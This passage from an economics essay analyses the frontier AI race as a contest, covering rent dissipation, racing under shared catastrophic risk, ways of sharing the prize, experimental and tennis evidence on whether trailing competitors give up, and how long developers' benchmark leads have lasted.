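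The market value is also roughly a continuation value, which in a contest is what a player expects to gain from this point on. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Investors who expected rivals to compete away nearly the whole prize would value the company at little more than its cash. In the incumbency contest with two-win challenges and many rounds to go, for example, even the incumbent's position is worth only 1/22 of the prize. Investors in Anthropic evidently expect much less of the prize to be competed away, though they may be wrong, and they are valuing a company that has already done well.

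### Private waste and social waste

Even a correct ratio would measure the rivals' loss from competing, which can be larger or smaller than society's loss. Some of the developers' spending is a transfer. If a developer pays $100 for chips that cost $40 to make, the other $60 is profit for the supplier, and society has used up only $40 of resources. If Garicano and Saa-Requejo are right about where the rents go, a good part of the developers' wasted prize is income for others.

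The ratio doesn't count what users gain from the race. In the example with revenue of 20√X, suppose the revenue comes from selling capacity at a price that falls as the industry builds more of it. The two firms' customers pay $300 billion for output that they value at $600 billion. Subtracting the firms' investment of $225 billion leaves society with a net gain of $375 billion, compared with $300 billion under a single owner. Society would gain most if investment were $400 billion, so the two firms invest too little by this standard, even though they invest more than twice the amount that would maximize their combined profit.

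Rungcharoenkitkul also measures investment against its social return and finds that firms invest too much. But in that model firms compete for a few dominant positions as well as for sales, and the example doesn't include that incentive. Whether the AI race wastes resources overall therefore depends on how much of the spending produces capacity that people want, and how much only determines who sells it.

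Risk to outsiders has the opposite effect. If faster development makes a catastrophe more likely, people who own no shares in any developer would bear most of the harm, and a ratio of spending to prize omits that harm.

### Races with a shared risk

Several models from 2026 add a possible disaster that would end the game for every developer. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms split limited resources between speed and safety, so competition reduces safety instead of raising spending. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk once AGI arrives, depending on the number of firms. The effect on risk reverses at the same number of firms above which they race for a prize with negative expected value.

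*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that advance at a fixed speed until each decides to stop for good. The more advanced firm's technology determines the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk is gone and they keep earning. In the paper's leading example, the firms' profits are shares of a prize.

Suppose the prize is fixed and each month of extra development raises a firm's odds against its rival by about 4%. A firm that is level with its rival can then increase its profit by 2% by going on alone for one more month, so it continues as long as the risk of disaster is below 2% a month. If that risk starts at zero and rises by a tenth of a percentage point each month, development stops after 20 months at the latest, by Fudenberg and Koh's upper bound. Their lower bound, about 14 months here, is when a firm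 would stop if its rival had never started.

By then, the chance that disaster has already happened is between 10% and 18%. The two firms take this risk to compete for a prize of fixed total size, and both would have been better off staying where they were. But development costs no money in the model, so the rent dissipation ratio would be zero.

These bounds assume that each firm immediately sees when the other stops. If they find out too slowly, in some equilibria both race until disaster is certain. If each firm strongly suspects that the other would never stop, this happens in every equilibrium.

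Tan (2026) is more pessimistic, finding in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a worse catastrophe doesn't deter the racers at all. If both sides suffer equally whoever causes it, the cost reduces the payoff from deploying first and the payoff from waiting by the same amount, so it cancels out. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh's other model, has the opposite result. When the risk is high enough, slowing down is the only equilibrium in which firms respond just to the current state of the race. The results differ because the rival in Tan's model presses on regardless, so waiting offers no protection, while the rival in Fudenberg and Koh's models also wants to avoid disaster, so a firm that slows down can make everyone safer, including itself.

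Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates how much the prize matters. It covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing to devote to making models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, each lab keeps a business of some value, and one also wins a commercial prize. The prize makes up half of the industry's total value, and a lab that arrives a year before a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning it.

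An extra month of delay can lower the risk by giving safety research more time. Under a common rule for all three labs, the month would be worthwhile if it reduced the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, enough to offset the loss from getting the profits later. A lab acting alone would need a reduction of at least 8.3 points, because it counts only a third of the hazard that its own research adds and because delay lowers its chance of winning the prize. The lower chance of winning accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 points.

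In Gan's baseline, the racing labs put half their computing into capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months, and the risk falls to 6%. Gan took the 75% as an input from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the scenario's speed. The model therefore can't show that real developers race because of the prize. Even within the model, the share of the difference in risk due to the prize depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first eliminates 91% of the difference, but removing it after each lab already counts all the hazard it causes eliminates only 39%.

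### Sharing the prize

The simplest way to weaken a contest is to give the loser part of the prize. Suppose two rivals agree in advance that the winner will get 80% of a fixed prize and the loser 20%. Each is sure of 20%, so they compete only for the remaining 60%, and their effort falls to 60% of what it would have been. In a best-of-three contest with lottery battles, they would spend 38% of the prize instead of 64%. Effort falls by the same proportion under any contest rule, including those that waste nearly the whole prize, because sharing shrinks every player's stake in every battle by the same factor.

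Gan's equations give a similar result for speed. If the labs divide half the prize equally and race for the other half, each month of head start is worth half as much. In equilibrium, this has the same effect as making the contest half as decisive, a case Gan calculates.

| Part of the prize divided equally | Computing spent on capability research | Months to the end of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
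|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Half | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| All | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |

Even complete sharing leaves twice the risk of the common rule, because each lab still ignores the harm its research does to the other two. In Gan's model, publishing every finding immediately would deal with both problems. No lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard it added, so all three would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

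Tan also proposes windfall clauses, which commit the winner to share part of its gains. If the shared percentage is high enough, neither side would deploy a system that it expected to do more harm than good. Making each developer liable for twice the damage that a catastrophe would do to one of them has the same effect in the model, because the game has two players and the damage falls on both. Tan concedes that no court could collect after an existential disaster, so liability would have to work by deterring developers beforehand.

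Sharing revenue can lead firms to invest too little when the prize is not fixed. In the example with revenue of 20√X, two firms that split all their revenue equally would invest only $25 billion between them, because each would get half of the revenue its own investment added. If they pooled half the revenue and competed for the rest, they would invest exactly $100 billion, the level that maximises their joint profit. The best level for society was $400 billion, so their customers would lose from either agreement unless slower development reduced the risk enough to make up for it.

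## Whether competitors who fall behind spend less

Models of long best-of-K contests and tugs-of-war predict low spending because both players ease off once one gets ahead. If players who fall behind keep spending, a rule under which old wins always count saves much less than the models imply. Most tests of the discouragement effect come from laboratories, where researchers can measure each player's spending, and from professional sport, where they can see only who wins.

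### A best-of-three with students

For *Best-of-Three Contest Experiments*, Mago, Sheremeta and Yates (2012) recruited 108 students at Chapman University. Each student played one of three versions of the contest 20 times, against a new anonymous opponent each time. The plain version is the best-of-three from the earlier examples, with lottery battles and a prize of 100 experimental francs (worth $4). In theory, two equal players would together spend 64 francs on it, but pairs of students spent 122.

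| Average spending per player, in francs | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| First battle | 16.4 | 22.2 |
| Second battle, player ahead | 14.1 | 28.5 |
| Second battle, player behind | 4.7 | 23.5 |
| Third battle, winner of the second | 25.0 | 33.2 |
| Third battle, loser of the second | 25.0 | 31.7 |
| Whole contest | 32.0 | 60.8 |

Players who were behind spent significantly less than players who were ahead, but this discouragement effect was much smaller than predicted. Trailing players spent more than four-fifths as much as leaders, rather than the predicted third, and slightly more than they had spent on the first battle. As a result, 39% of the contests went to a third battle, compared with the predicted 25%.

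People overspend in almost all contest experiments, including those with a single battle, so the score doesn't explain all of the excess. The table shows that students spent about a third more than predicted when the score was level. When it wasn't, leaders spent twice the predicted amount and trailing players five times. If everyone had overspent by a third throughout, each pair would have used up about 85% of the prize instead of 122%. More than half of the excess came from the second battle, the only one where discouragement should have kept spending down.

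Trailing players also lost money, on average, by fighting on instead of giving up. A player who drew level won the last battle about half the time, which was worth 50 francs on average, and spent about 33 francs on it. Drawing level was therefore worth about 17 francs, yet trailing players spent 23.5 francs for a chance to do it.

Mago and colleagues discuss several reasons for this. Some people pay for the pleasure of winning, and in an earlier experiment of Sheremeta's, about half the subjects spent money to win a contest with a prize of zero. Others may want to beat their opponent more than they want to earn money. Sunk costs may matter too, since students who had spent more on the first two battles also spent more on the third. But people who bid high in every battle would produce much the same pattern. Spending fell with practice but was still well above the prediction in the last five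 contests. It also varied widely between students, from an average of 11 francs per contest for one to 128 for another.

In another version, each battle had its own prize of 25 francs. Trailing players spent 28 francs on the second battle. The two players' combined spending equalled about 95% of all the prize money, compared with a predicted 63%.

### Other contests in the laboratory

In theory, two equal players in a series of all-pay battles should do all their spending in the first battle. Mago and Sheremeta (2016), in *Multi-Battle Contests: An Experimental Study*, tested this with a best-of-three contest. Their subjects spent less than predicted on the first battle and more on the later ones, and 38% of the contests reached a third battle, when none should have. In Zou and Cai's *Group Size Effect in Sequential Multi-battle Contests*, the winner of the first battle took the prize 75%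 of the time, compared with a predicted 100%. Overall spending was higher than predicted in both studies.

A later study by Mago and Sheremeta (2017) tests more directly whether players spend less when they know the score. In theory, they should spend less on three lottery battles in sequence than on three at once, but the subjects spent significantly more in the sequence. Early winners still had an advantage. But both players overspent in every battle, which more than cancelled the expected saving.

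Total spending rose with the number of rivals. Zou and Cai had 120 people at Virginia Tech compete in groups of three or six for a prize of 1,000 tokens, which went to the first player to win two battles. Each person played 12 contests with lottery battles and 12 with all-pay battles. In the three-player lottery contests, the two players who had lost the first battle should have spent 31 tokens each on the second but spent 207. With all-pay battles, they should have spent nothing but spent 254. The average losses imply that three players together spent about 1.8 times the prize with lottery battles and 2.1 times with all-pay battles. Groups of six spent about three times the prize with lottery battles and 3.7 times with all-pay battles.

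Longer races give similar results. Zizzo's patent-race experiment (2002) paired subjects in a lottery race to ten wins. As Zou and Cai summarise it, leaders did not spend significantly more than followers, and followers didn't necessarily drop out as the gap widened. However, the subjects had limited budgets, so they also had to decide how to spread their money over the rounds. In Klumpp's model of fixed budgets, players who fall behind have no reason to spend less, so Zizzo's subjects may have been responding reasonably to their budgets.

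Gelder and Kovenock (2017) had pairs of players race 20 times to win four all-pay battles, with and without a penalty for the loser. Players who fell behind were predicted to give up when there was no penalty and make a last stand when the penalty was large. Both patterns appeared, and their frequency changed with the penalty roughly as predicted. Most often, however, players raised their bids as the contest went on.

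In *The tug-of-war in the laboratory* (Deck and Sheremeta, 2018), subjects often bid less than predicted in the first battle and more than predicted after it, and bids tended to rise the longer the contest lasted. One finding, however, supports the idea that distance from winning discourages people. Increasing the lead needed to win reduced bidding by more than a smaller prize or greater impatience did, though the theory predicted the same effect from all three.

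Being the weaker player from the start also discourages people. Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech studied all-pay auctions between unequal players and found that helping the weaker one, with a cap on bids or a favourable rule for ties, significantly reduced discouragement. In the best-of-three experiments, the player who was behind was as strong as its opponent but had lost a battle. A developer with half its rival's computing power is more like the weaker player in the auctions, while one whose latest training run went badly is more like the player who lost a battle.

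### Tennis

Professional athletes have years of practice and a lot to gain from winning, so their matches are a useful check on results from students playing for a few dollars. The winner of the first set in a tennis match usually wins the second as well, but there are at least three possible explanations. The loser may have less to fight for, the winner may be the better player, or winning the first set may have made the winner more confident.

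Malueg and Yates (2010) tried to separate strategic discouragement from a confidence effect in best-of-three tennis matches. They studied players whom the betting odds rated as equal, to remove differences in ability, and used the third set to test for confidence. At one set all, both players have the same amount at stake, but the one who has just won the second set should still be feeling confident. They found that the winner of the first set had an advantage in the second, but the winner of the second had none in the third. This fits strategic discouragement and counts against a confidence effect. Mago and colleagues found the same two results in the laboratory, where they could observe effort directly.

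The tennis result is weaker than it looks, though, because betting odds can't capture everything about form on the day, and the differences they miss produce the same pattern as discouragement. Suppose one player is in better form and wins each set with probability 70%, but bettors can't tell which player it is. The winner of the first set then wins the second 58% of the time, even if neither player's effort changes. If they split the first two sets, the winner of the second has an even chance in the third.

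Gauriot and Page (2019) removed differences in ability by looking at tennis balls that land very close to a line. Whether such a ball is in or out is mostly luck, so the players who win these points are no better on average than the players who lose them. Among men, winning one of these points made a player more likely to win the next, which is consistent with leaders and followers having unequal incentives. They found no such effect among women. The effect among men could also arise because a lucky point raises a player's confidence.

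Evidence from other sports is mixed. Descamps, Ke and Page (2022) cite several studies, including Ferrall and Smith's work on championship series, which found that an early win did not help, or even hurt. In their own best-of-three experiment, subjects competed at a real task, and a random element in the scoring gave some of them an early win by luck. Those subjects were more likely to win again. This seemed to happen because the early winners and losers drew conclusions about which of them was stronger, and unequal incentives did not explain the effect.

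That mechanism is missing from the standard models, in which both players know from the start that they are equal. It could matter more for AI developers than for tennis players, who have usually seen each other play. A developer that loses the race for one generation of models also learns something about its rival's methods and talent, and it might cut its spending because it expects to lose again. But if it blames the loss on one bad decision, it has little reason to spend less.

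### An experiment on an AI race

Competitors in a race can take risks as well as spend money. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, let players gain speed by taking risks. They recruited participants online, paired them and analysed the choices of 338 people. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward by one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. The player with more steps then won 100 units of experimental currency, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

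Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out all its earnings from the race. The more often the player had chosen unsafe development, the higher the risk. For a player who always chose it, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version.

Fernández Domingos and Han found neither of the two effects they had registered in advance to test. People chose unsafe development about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. In a version the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, people chose unsafe development 64% of the time.

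The result in the paper's title comes from a later, exploratory analysis. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing unsafe development by about 34%, enough to turn a 50% chance into 57%. The effect is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimate points the other way, with players who were ahead taking more risks. A single estimate of the effect of position across all situations shows no clear sign that players who were behind took more risks.

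The evidence that players copy each other is much firmer. In close races, players who had just chosen safe development had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to unsafe development if their rival had just made an unsafe choice. This is still only an association, because both players' choices depend on what happened earlier.

The rules also give trailing players a special reason to gamble. A loser keeps its earnings from the individual rounds however many risks it took, so a trailing player loses nothing by taking risks unless it catches up. A real developer can have an accident while it is still behind. The experiment also leaves out harm to others, since a setback affects only the player who took the risk.

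### Language models as players

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. They compared 60 sequences of play from each of seven models with the play of 340 people from the original experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%, but its sequences of choices were not much like people's.

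The models didn't respond consistently to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20% of the time when in the lead and 33% when last. For GPT-5.4-nano the figures were 84% and 86%. When the prompt described the company's executive as keen on risk, GPT-5-nano took more risks in the lead than in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect this is partly because a player who has made many unsafe choices is more likely to be ahead. The description of the executive had a far larger effect than position. Going from the most cautious executive to the most daring raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

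It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a round only 22% of the time. They describe all their findings as exploratory. The results are some evidence of how these models follow prompts, but very little evidence of how a company would behave after losing its lead.

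### When the trailing player cuts safety instead

The standard models count only effort that uses up the player's resources, usually money. A developer that skips six months of testing can move faster while spending less. A measure of rent dissipation would then show less effort, as the discouragement effect predicts, even though the race had become more dangerous.

The experimental game shows how large the hidden loss can be. In the version with a maximum risk of 60% and a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose safe development tie and earn 59 units each, including 50 from splitting the prize. If both always choose unsafe development, they still tie and earn 68 units each, but each has a 60% chance of losing everything, which reduces the expected payoff to 27. That is less than half of what safe development would have earned them, even though neither spent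 anything to compete. With a maximum risk of 10%, each would expect 61 units, slightly more than from safe development.

Discouragement may even make a trailing player less careful. Suppose the player who is one battle behind in a best-of-three with lottery battles can take a shortcut that improves its chances but might cause a disaster that leaves nobody with a prize. The leader would lose 43 times as much in the disaster as the trailing player, because the leader's position is worth that much more. The trailing player therefore has little reason to be careful, just as it has little reason to spend, unless it fears harm beyond the loss of the prize. The AI-race experiment only weakly supports this. Its evidence that players copy unsafe choices is stronger, and suggests that a leader might respond to such a shortcut by taking risks of its own.

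### From students and athletes to companies

The laboratory results probably exaggerate how much a trailing company would spend. The students in the best-of-three experiment received $15 in advance to cover their losses, and the prize was $4. At those stakes, someone can easily spend an extra dollar for the pleasure of winning. A company would need a much stronger reason to spend 122% of a prize worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The students also spent less as they gained experience over 20 attempts at the same contest, but AI developers are still in their first, so they may not learn to spend less in the same way.

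A large funding round could lead a company to compete more or less hard. Most contest models have no spending limits, usually because, as Mago and colleagues note, firms are assumed to be able to borrow in competitive capital markets. Experiments suggest that budgets affect bids even when theory predicts they shouldn't. In *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict*, Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam gave subjects low, medium or high budgets in a lottery contest where the predicted bid was the same for all three. Bids were higher with medium budgets than with low or high ones.

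The bigger difference is that a student who has fallen behind can keep bidding without anyone's permission. A developer that spends more than it earns has to go back to investors, who can compare its prospects with those of its rivals and refuse. They can therefore force it to spend less even though its founders may not be discouraged. This check is weaker if the developer belongs to a large, profitable company that can cover years of losses without outside money, or if investors are reluctant to write off what they have already put in.

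Tennis players, like companies, are experienced and compete for high stakes, and the tennis evidence is the more favourable to the theory. But the sets of a match are played within hours of each other, the players can't raise money between them, and nobody can measure their effort. On balance, the evidence supports the direction of the discouragement effect better than its size. Competitors who fall behind tend to do somewhat less than those ahead, but in the laboratory the difference was too small to save much of the prize. The 64% figure for a best-of-three is therefore a better estimate of what disciplined, well-informed rivals would spend than of what AI developers will spend. Developers may well spend more if their backers let them.

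## How long leads last among frontier AI developers

The share of the prize that AI developers waste depends partly on how long a lead lasts. Under an exchangeable rule, an old win counts as much as a new one, whereas in the contests that waste nearly the whole prize, a later loss can cancel an old win. Public rankings of AI models show which developer led on each date, so they give some evidence of which kind of contest the developers are in.

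### Who has led, and for how long

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one index, on an arbitrary scale that puts GPT-5 at 150. The table lists the models that have led this index, grouped by developer, with the lengths of the leads calculated from Epoch's data. Anthropic's count stops at 1 September 2026, the date of the latest data.

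| Developer in front | From | Days | Leading models, with days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 194 | o1-mini (96), o1 (98) |
| Google | 25 March 2025 | 22 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 | o3 (55), o3-pro (58), GPT-5 (61), GPT-5 Pro (42) |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 | GPT-5.2 Pro (56), GPT-5.3 Codex (28), GPT-5.4 Pro (49), GPT-5.5 Pro (47) |
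| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 84 or more | Claude Fable 5 |

OpenAI's GPT-4 held the longest lead on record, at 352 days from March 2023. Epoch counts 17 leaders between then and June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks.

That figure makes the lead look less stable than it was, because many of the new leading models replaced a model from the same company. Since the start of 2025, the leading model has changed 11 times, but the leading developer has changed only five times. OpenAI led for 479 of the 524 days from 1 January 2025 to 9 June 2026 (91%).

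First place has moved between companies more often on the index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models. The next table lists the index's leaders in 2026. The firm has replaced its tests several times, so scores in different rows are not always comparable.

| First place from | Model | Score, and the next best | Time in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 50, 49 | 5 weeks at most |
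| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 53, 51 | 2 weeks |
| 19 February | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 57, 53 | Unclear |
| Late May | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | Unclear | About a week |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Nearly 5 points ahead of other developers | 45 days |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 61, 60 | 39 days |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 66, 63 | Unclear |
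| By 27 October | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 58, 57 | Ended on 28 October |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 59, 58 | 12 days |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 65, 59 | Still first on 18 November |

Carbon's lead shows that first place can mean little. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), it came top in only four of the index's nine tests. It was second to Opus 5.5 as a coding agent, and at least three models, including xAI's Grok 4.7, beat it on a test of office work. Google had opened it only to selected users, so the lead probably brought in little new business. Claude Fable 5.2, the model that displaced it, came out on 9 November, according to Voss's *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) shows that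 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon had also passed Carbon by 18 November, which left it fourth at best three weeks after it took the lead.

### How far to trust the rankings

The two indices often rank different developers first. OpenAI led Epoch's index continuously from December 2025 to June 2026, while the lead on Artificial Analysis's index passed from OpenAI to Anthropic, then to Google, and later back to Anthropic. In February, The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the model was four points ahead of Opus 4.6. On Epoch's index, it scores slightly below Opus 4.6 and has never led.

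Ordinary users rank the developers differently again. On the Arena leaderboard, people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Anthropic led with a score of 1,503 and OpenAI was fourth with 1,481 (Stanford HAI, 2026). Under the chess-style formula used for such ratings, a 22-point gap means voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53% of the time.

Many leads are also smaller than the measurement error. Epoch counts any increase as a change at the top. It puts Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, each with a margin of error of about three points either way. In another version of Epoch's data, GPT-5.5 Pro is still ahead. In August, when Artificial Analysis changed the software that marks its tests, one of Meta's models gained 2.7 points, more than several of the leads in the table.

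Benchmarks also become less informative as models approach full marks, because scores bunch together and make a race look closer than it is. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 were tied at 73 on the Artificial Analysis index at the end of 2025, according to Aigazine. When harder tests replaced the old ones in January, the top score fell to 50, GPT-5.2 took a narrow lead, and Claude Opus 4.5 moved ahead of Gemini, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*.

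The record covers few unreleased models, which is its most serious gap. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* notes that when Anthropic released Opus 4.8 in May, it already had a stronger class of models, called Mythos, that most customers could not use. Epoch lists an early Mythos model but gives no score for it. OpenAI's long lead on the index may therefore have held only among released models. Developers may not know how their rivals' unreleased models score either.

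### Why changes of leader prove little

First place would change regularly even if two developers were equally capable. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, or about one point every 26 days. Suppose two equal developers take turns releasing models, with a new model every two months. Each model would beat the previous one by more than two points, so first place would change at every release even though neither developer gained a meaningful lead. Staggered releases like these probably explain some of the turnover in the tables.

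Close rivals also trade wins in a tug-of-war, where past wins always keep their full value. In a tug-of-war with square-root battles, the loser of the first battle wins the second 39% of the time, compared with 33% in the consecutive-win contest with lottery battles. The winner changes more often in the tug-of-war here, despite its longer memory, because its battles are noisier.

A better test is whether an earlier win still helps after a later loss. If a developer wins several battles in a row and then loses one, in a lottery tug-of-war it is still ahead and wins the next battle at least 81% of the time. But in a consecutive-win contest, the loss erases its streak, and the rival that just beat it becomes the two-to-one favourite.

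### Whether old wins still help

Each new leader on Epoch's index can be counted as the winner of a battle. Google interrupted a run of OpenAI wins in March 2025 and again in November 2025, and OpenAI won the next battle both times. OpenAI would have had a one-in-nine chance of winning both if each loss had erased its advantage, and about a two-in-three chance or better if its old wins still counted. This suggests that old wins still count after a loss, though two cases are very little evidence.

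Other parts of the same record suggest the opposite. OpenAI lost to Google in November 2025 after four wins in a row, and to Anthropic in June 2026 after four more. In a lottery tug-of-war, a player who is four behind has about a 1 in 30 million chance of winning the next battle. Under the consecutive-win rule, a player facing a streak of four has a 14% chance. Arguably, o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro were only stronger versions of models OpenAI already had, which would cut the first streak to two. Google's chance in a lottery tug-of-war would still have been only about 2%.

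These facts could still fit a long memory if luck played a larger part in each battle. In a tug-of-war with square-root battles, a player who is three behind still wins one time in five. OpenAI's comebacks may also have had nothing to do with its earlier wins, since a developer with better researchers or more computing power would win most generations under any rule.

How developers catch up is more informative. In an exchangeable contest, a player who is several wins behind has to win them back one at a time, but Google did not. After leading the Artificial Analysis index in February 2026, it released no large model for more than seven months. By late September, the model that had led in February scored 30 on a revised version of the index, and Google's best model was 12 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google then drew level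 with GPT-6 Astra in a single release. It was in first place four weeks later.

The number of benchmark wins is also a poor guide to commercial position. ProPakistani notes that before June 2026, Anthropic had not led Epoch's index since Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. OpenAI led for most of those two years. Yet by the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was well above OpenAI's. Benchmarks may miss what customers pay for, in which case Anthropic had been ahead in ways that Epoch's index doesn't measure.

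On balance, leads in model quality look short-lived. A developer can lose one within weeks, and a rival with enough money can close a large gap in one step. Developers keep the means to try again for much longer than they keep a lead.

### What lets an advantage build up

Computing capacity is the clearest example. *The Warring States Period*, an essay for investors from July 2026, attributes Google's position to a decade of investment in its own AI chips. Developers that run short of capacity pay high prices for more. According to the essay, Google's parent company, Alphabet, rents about 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month, or roughly $100,000 per chip per year. A reader commenting on the essay estimates that this is four times the usual price under a long-term contract.

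Revenue is the most direct way for one win to help with the next, because income from the current model pays for its successor. The essay puts Anthropic's revenue in July at an annual rate of over $60 billion. But it also points out that Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX can finance repeated attempts from their other businesses. That funding lasts, but they didn't earn it by winning earlier generations of models. It makes the contestants unequal from the start, which is different from earlier wins having a lasting effect on later races.

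User data from a popular model could also help with the next one, but a developer that is behind can buy data. SpaceX acquired the coding tool Cursor and used its data to train Grok 4.5. That model scored 153.9 on Epoch's index in July, compared with 149.2 for a test version of Grok 4.3 in April. Data that ties individual users to a product is harder to buy. The essay gives the example of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, which a customer would lose by switching.

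AI that speeds up AI research could turn a small lead into a permanent one. The essay describes some early signs of this and predicts that money and talent will gather around the first developer that shows clear results. If the process were already well under way, leads should be growing. Fable 5 started nearly five points ahead of any other developer's model in June, according to Artificial Analysis. By late July, The Decoder reported GPT-5.6 Sol only one point behind it, although the tests had changed. In November, Fable 5.2 led Carbon by six points, and Neon reduced Anthropic's lead over Google to four points within nine days. These figures show no widening gap, but public models are weak evidence on this question because a developer can use its best system for research long before releasing it.

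### What wears a lead away

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one, which lets a follower copy some of the leader's abilities without repeating all of its research. *The Warring States Period* reports that Anthropic's coding tool secretly sent back users' time zones, mainly to prevent large-scale distillation by Chinese developers. Anthropic evidently took the threat seriously enough to risk its customers' trust.

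Following is also much cheaper than leading. V4-Pro, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in April 2026, almost matched GPT-5's score from eight months earlier. Epoch's estimates imply that V4-Pro took about a seventh as much computing to train as GPT-5, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Better methods explain part of the saving. AI World's *The real cost of AI* (2026) argues that American export controls limited DeepSeek's access to advanced chips and so pushed it to find these methods. The same source puts the cost of the final training run for the earlier V3 model at about $5.5 million, excluding the research leading up to it.

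V4-Pro is an open-weight model. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, describes a "rubber-band dynamic" in which open models keep closing the gap to the frontier within months. Epoch's scores allow a rough check of how far behind each open model was, measured by the time since a leading model first scored higher. DeepSeek's R1 was about one month behind in January 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking was seven months behind in November 2025, Kimi K2.6 five months in April 2026, and GLM-5.2 seven months in June. The gap keeps closing in the sense that open models soon reach any given score, but they were further behind in mid-2026 than at the start of 2025.

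The gap has also grown on two other measures. On the Arena leaderboard, the best closed model led the best open one by 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024, according to Stanford HAI. On Artificial Analysis's index, the gap jumped from 3 points to 12 in October 2026, when the firm replaced several tests and based most of the index on questions or answers that developers can't see. Harder tests tend to spread scores out, but the old tests may also have understated the gap. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open models tune them more heavily to public benchmarks, which would raise their scores on those tests.

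A lag of about half a year lets a leader charge more for its best model only briefly. To keep charging more, it needs a new model before open models catch up, so a past win is worth little by itself.

Staff also take knowledge with them when they leave. After Meta fell behind, it hired researchers from its rivals with what *The Warring States Period* calls "athlete-tier compensation packages". Its next family of models was far closer to the frontier, but hiring was only one of several changes, so it is hard to tell how much the new researchers contributed.

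A new training method can devalue everyone's earlier work at once. The best example is reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI released the first one in September 2024. The top score on Epoch's index then rose by 14 points a year, up from 6. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model without this kind of reasoning, scored five points lower than o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had released two months earlier.

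Unlike the random resets in Deng and colleagues' model, this change did not erase the lead, because the developer already in front introduced it. But OpenAI did not have the method to itself for long. By January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 had beaten the score that had put o1-mini in the lead four months earlier.

### What the developers who fell behind did

The theory predicts that a developer several wins behind will almost stop spending. AI World makes a similar point, citing a 2005 study of British firms by Aghion and others that found the most innovation where competitors were closely matched. Meta and SpaceX's xAI both fell well behind but kept spending. The table shows their positions, calculated from Epoch's scores.

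| Model | Released | Points behind the leader | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Meta's Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 11.6 | 7 |
| Meta's Muse Spark | April 2026 | 6.0 | 5 |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 7.3 | 6 |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | 0.6 | 3 |
| xAI's Grok 4.20 | February 2026 | 4.1 | 3 |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta | April 2026 | 9.4 | 8 |
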